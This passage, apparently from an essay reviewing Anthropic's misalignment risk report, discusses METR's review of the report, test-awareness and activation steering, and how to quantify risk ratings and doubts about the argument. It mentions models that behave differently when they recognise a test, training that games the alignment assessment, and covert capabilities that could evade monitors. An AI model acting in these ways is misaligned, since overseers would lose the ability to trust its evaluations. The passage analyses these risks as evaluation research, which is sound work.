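Researchers need evidence from inside the model or from conditions it does not recognise as a test. Apollo Research recommends giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then, for example, steer its internal activity during an alignment test, as researchers did with Mythos Preview. If the model behaves the same when steering suppresses its suspicion that it is being tested, the original record of its behaviour becomes more credible. Steering could also change the model in other ways,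 so one good result would not be conclusive.

### METR's review

METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed with its rating of the risk as low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved part of its methodology after hearing from Anthropic, but did not change its conclusions.

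METR had seen more material for its earlier reviews. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It supplied additional materials for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. In that review, METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though further analysis would have helped in places.

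A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether Anthropic left something out or misread a transcript. If the report omits a serious incident, METR will miss it too. METR's agreement therefore supports the report's reasoning but adds little evidence that models have not misbehaved. METR's separate investigation of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents could add more because it includes transcripts.

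Anthropic also had Claude review the argument and published the review in the report. Claude raised the concern that training might have taught models to do well in the alignment assessment without making them equally safe elsewhere. The criticism is pertinent, but a favourable review from Claude would have deserved little weight, since the assessment concerns Claude models.

### Ratings in words and numbers

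Anthropic did not define "low" as a range of probabilities. It thought its claims, taken at face value, supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The rating therefore combines an estimate of the risk with the company's confidence in that estimate. Raising the rating was reasonable, because the chance that an argument is flawed adds to the risk. But a reader can't tell how much Anthropic added, or whether another month of clean monitoring should bring the rating back down.

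Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium", while METR accepted "low". If both gave numerical probabilities, readers could tell whether they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe or use different words for the same chance.

Verbal ratings are also hard to combine. Suppose "unlikely" can mean anything from 5% to 30%, and "likely to be mitigated" can mean that anything from 10% to 40% of the harm remains. Multiplying the two gives anything from 0.5% to 12%, a 24-fold range that doesn't yet account for how severe the harm would be. Anthropic's argument combines many such phrases, including "somewhat unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

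Putting a number on confidence would not remove the uncertainty. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox, Krook and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model is unable to give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to justify numerical values, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models carry out a Delphi exercise, in which panelists make separate estimates, consider each other's reasons and revise. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, particularly if the models on the panel have similar training.

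Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to rank "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt an argument, so that developers can investigate the most important ones first. A simple version multiplies the chance that a doubt is justified by how much it would increase the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, which would make the risk 50 times as high, and a 20% chance that Anthropic overlooked a pathway, which would double it. The first doubt adds 4.9 times the original risk and the second adds 0.2 times. Anthropic should then investigate covert capabilities first, although the other doubt is twice as likely to be justified. This ranking would hold despite large errors in the guesses. Even if the chance that Claim 1 is false were only 1%, that doubt would still add more than twice as much risk as the other.

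Anthropic can best defend numbers for quantities it can measure, such as the share of activity it monitors and the share of known attempts its monitors catch. It could publish a range for the chance that a misaligned model could act covertly, along with its reasons. A range of 1% to 30% would put the remaining chance of misalignment in the earlier example between about 0.7% and 3.6%. A reader who disagreed could substitute another value and see whether the conclusion changed.
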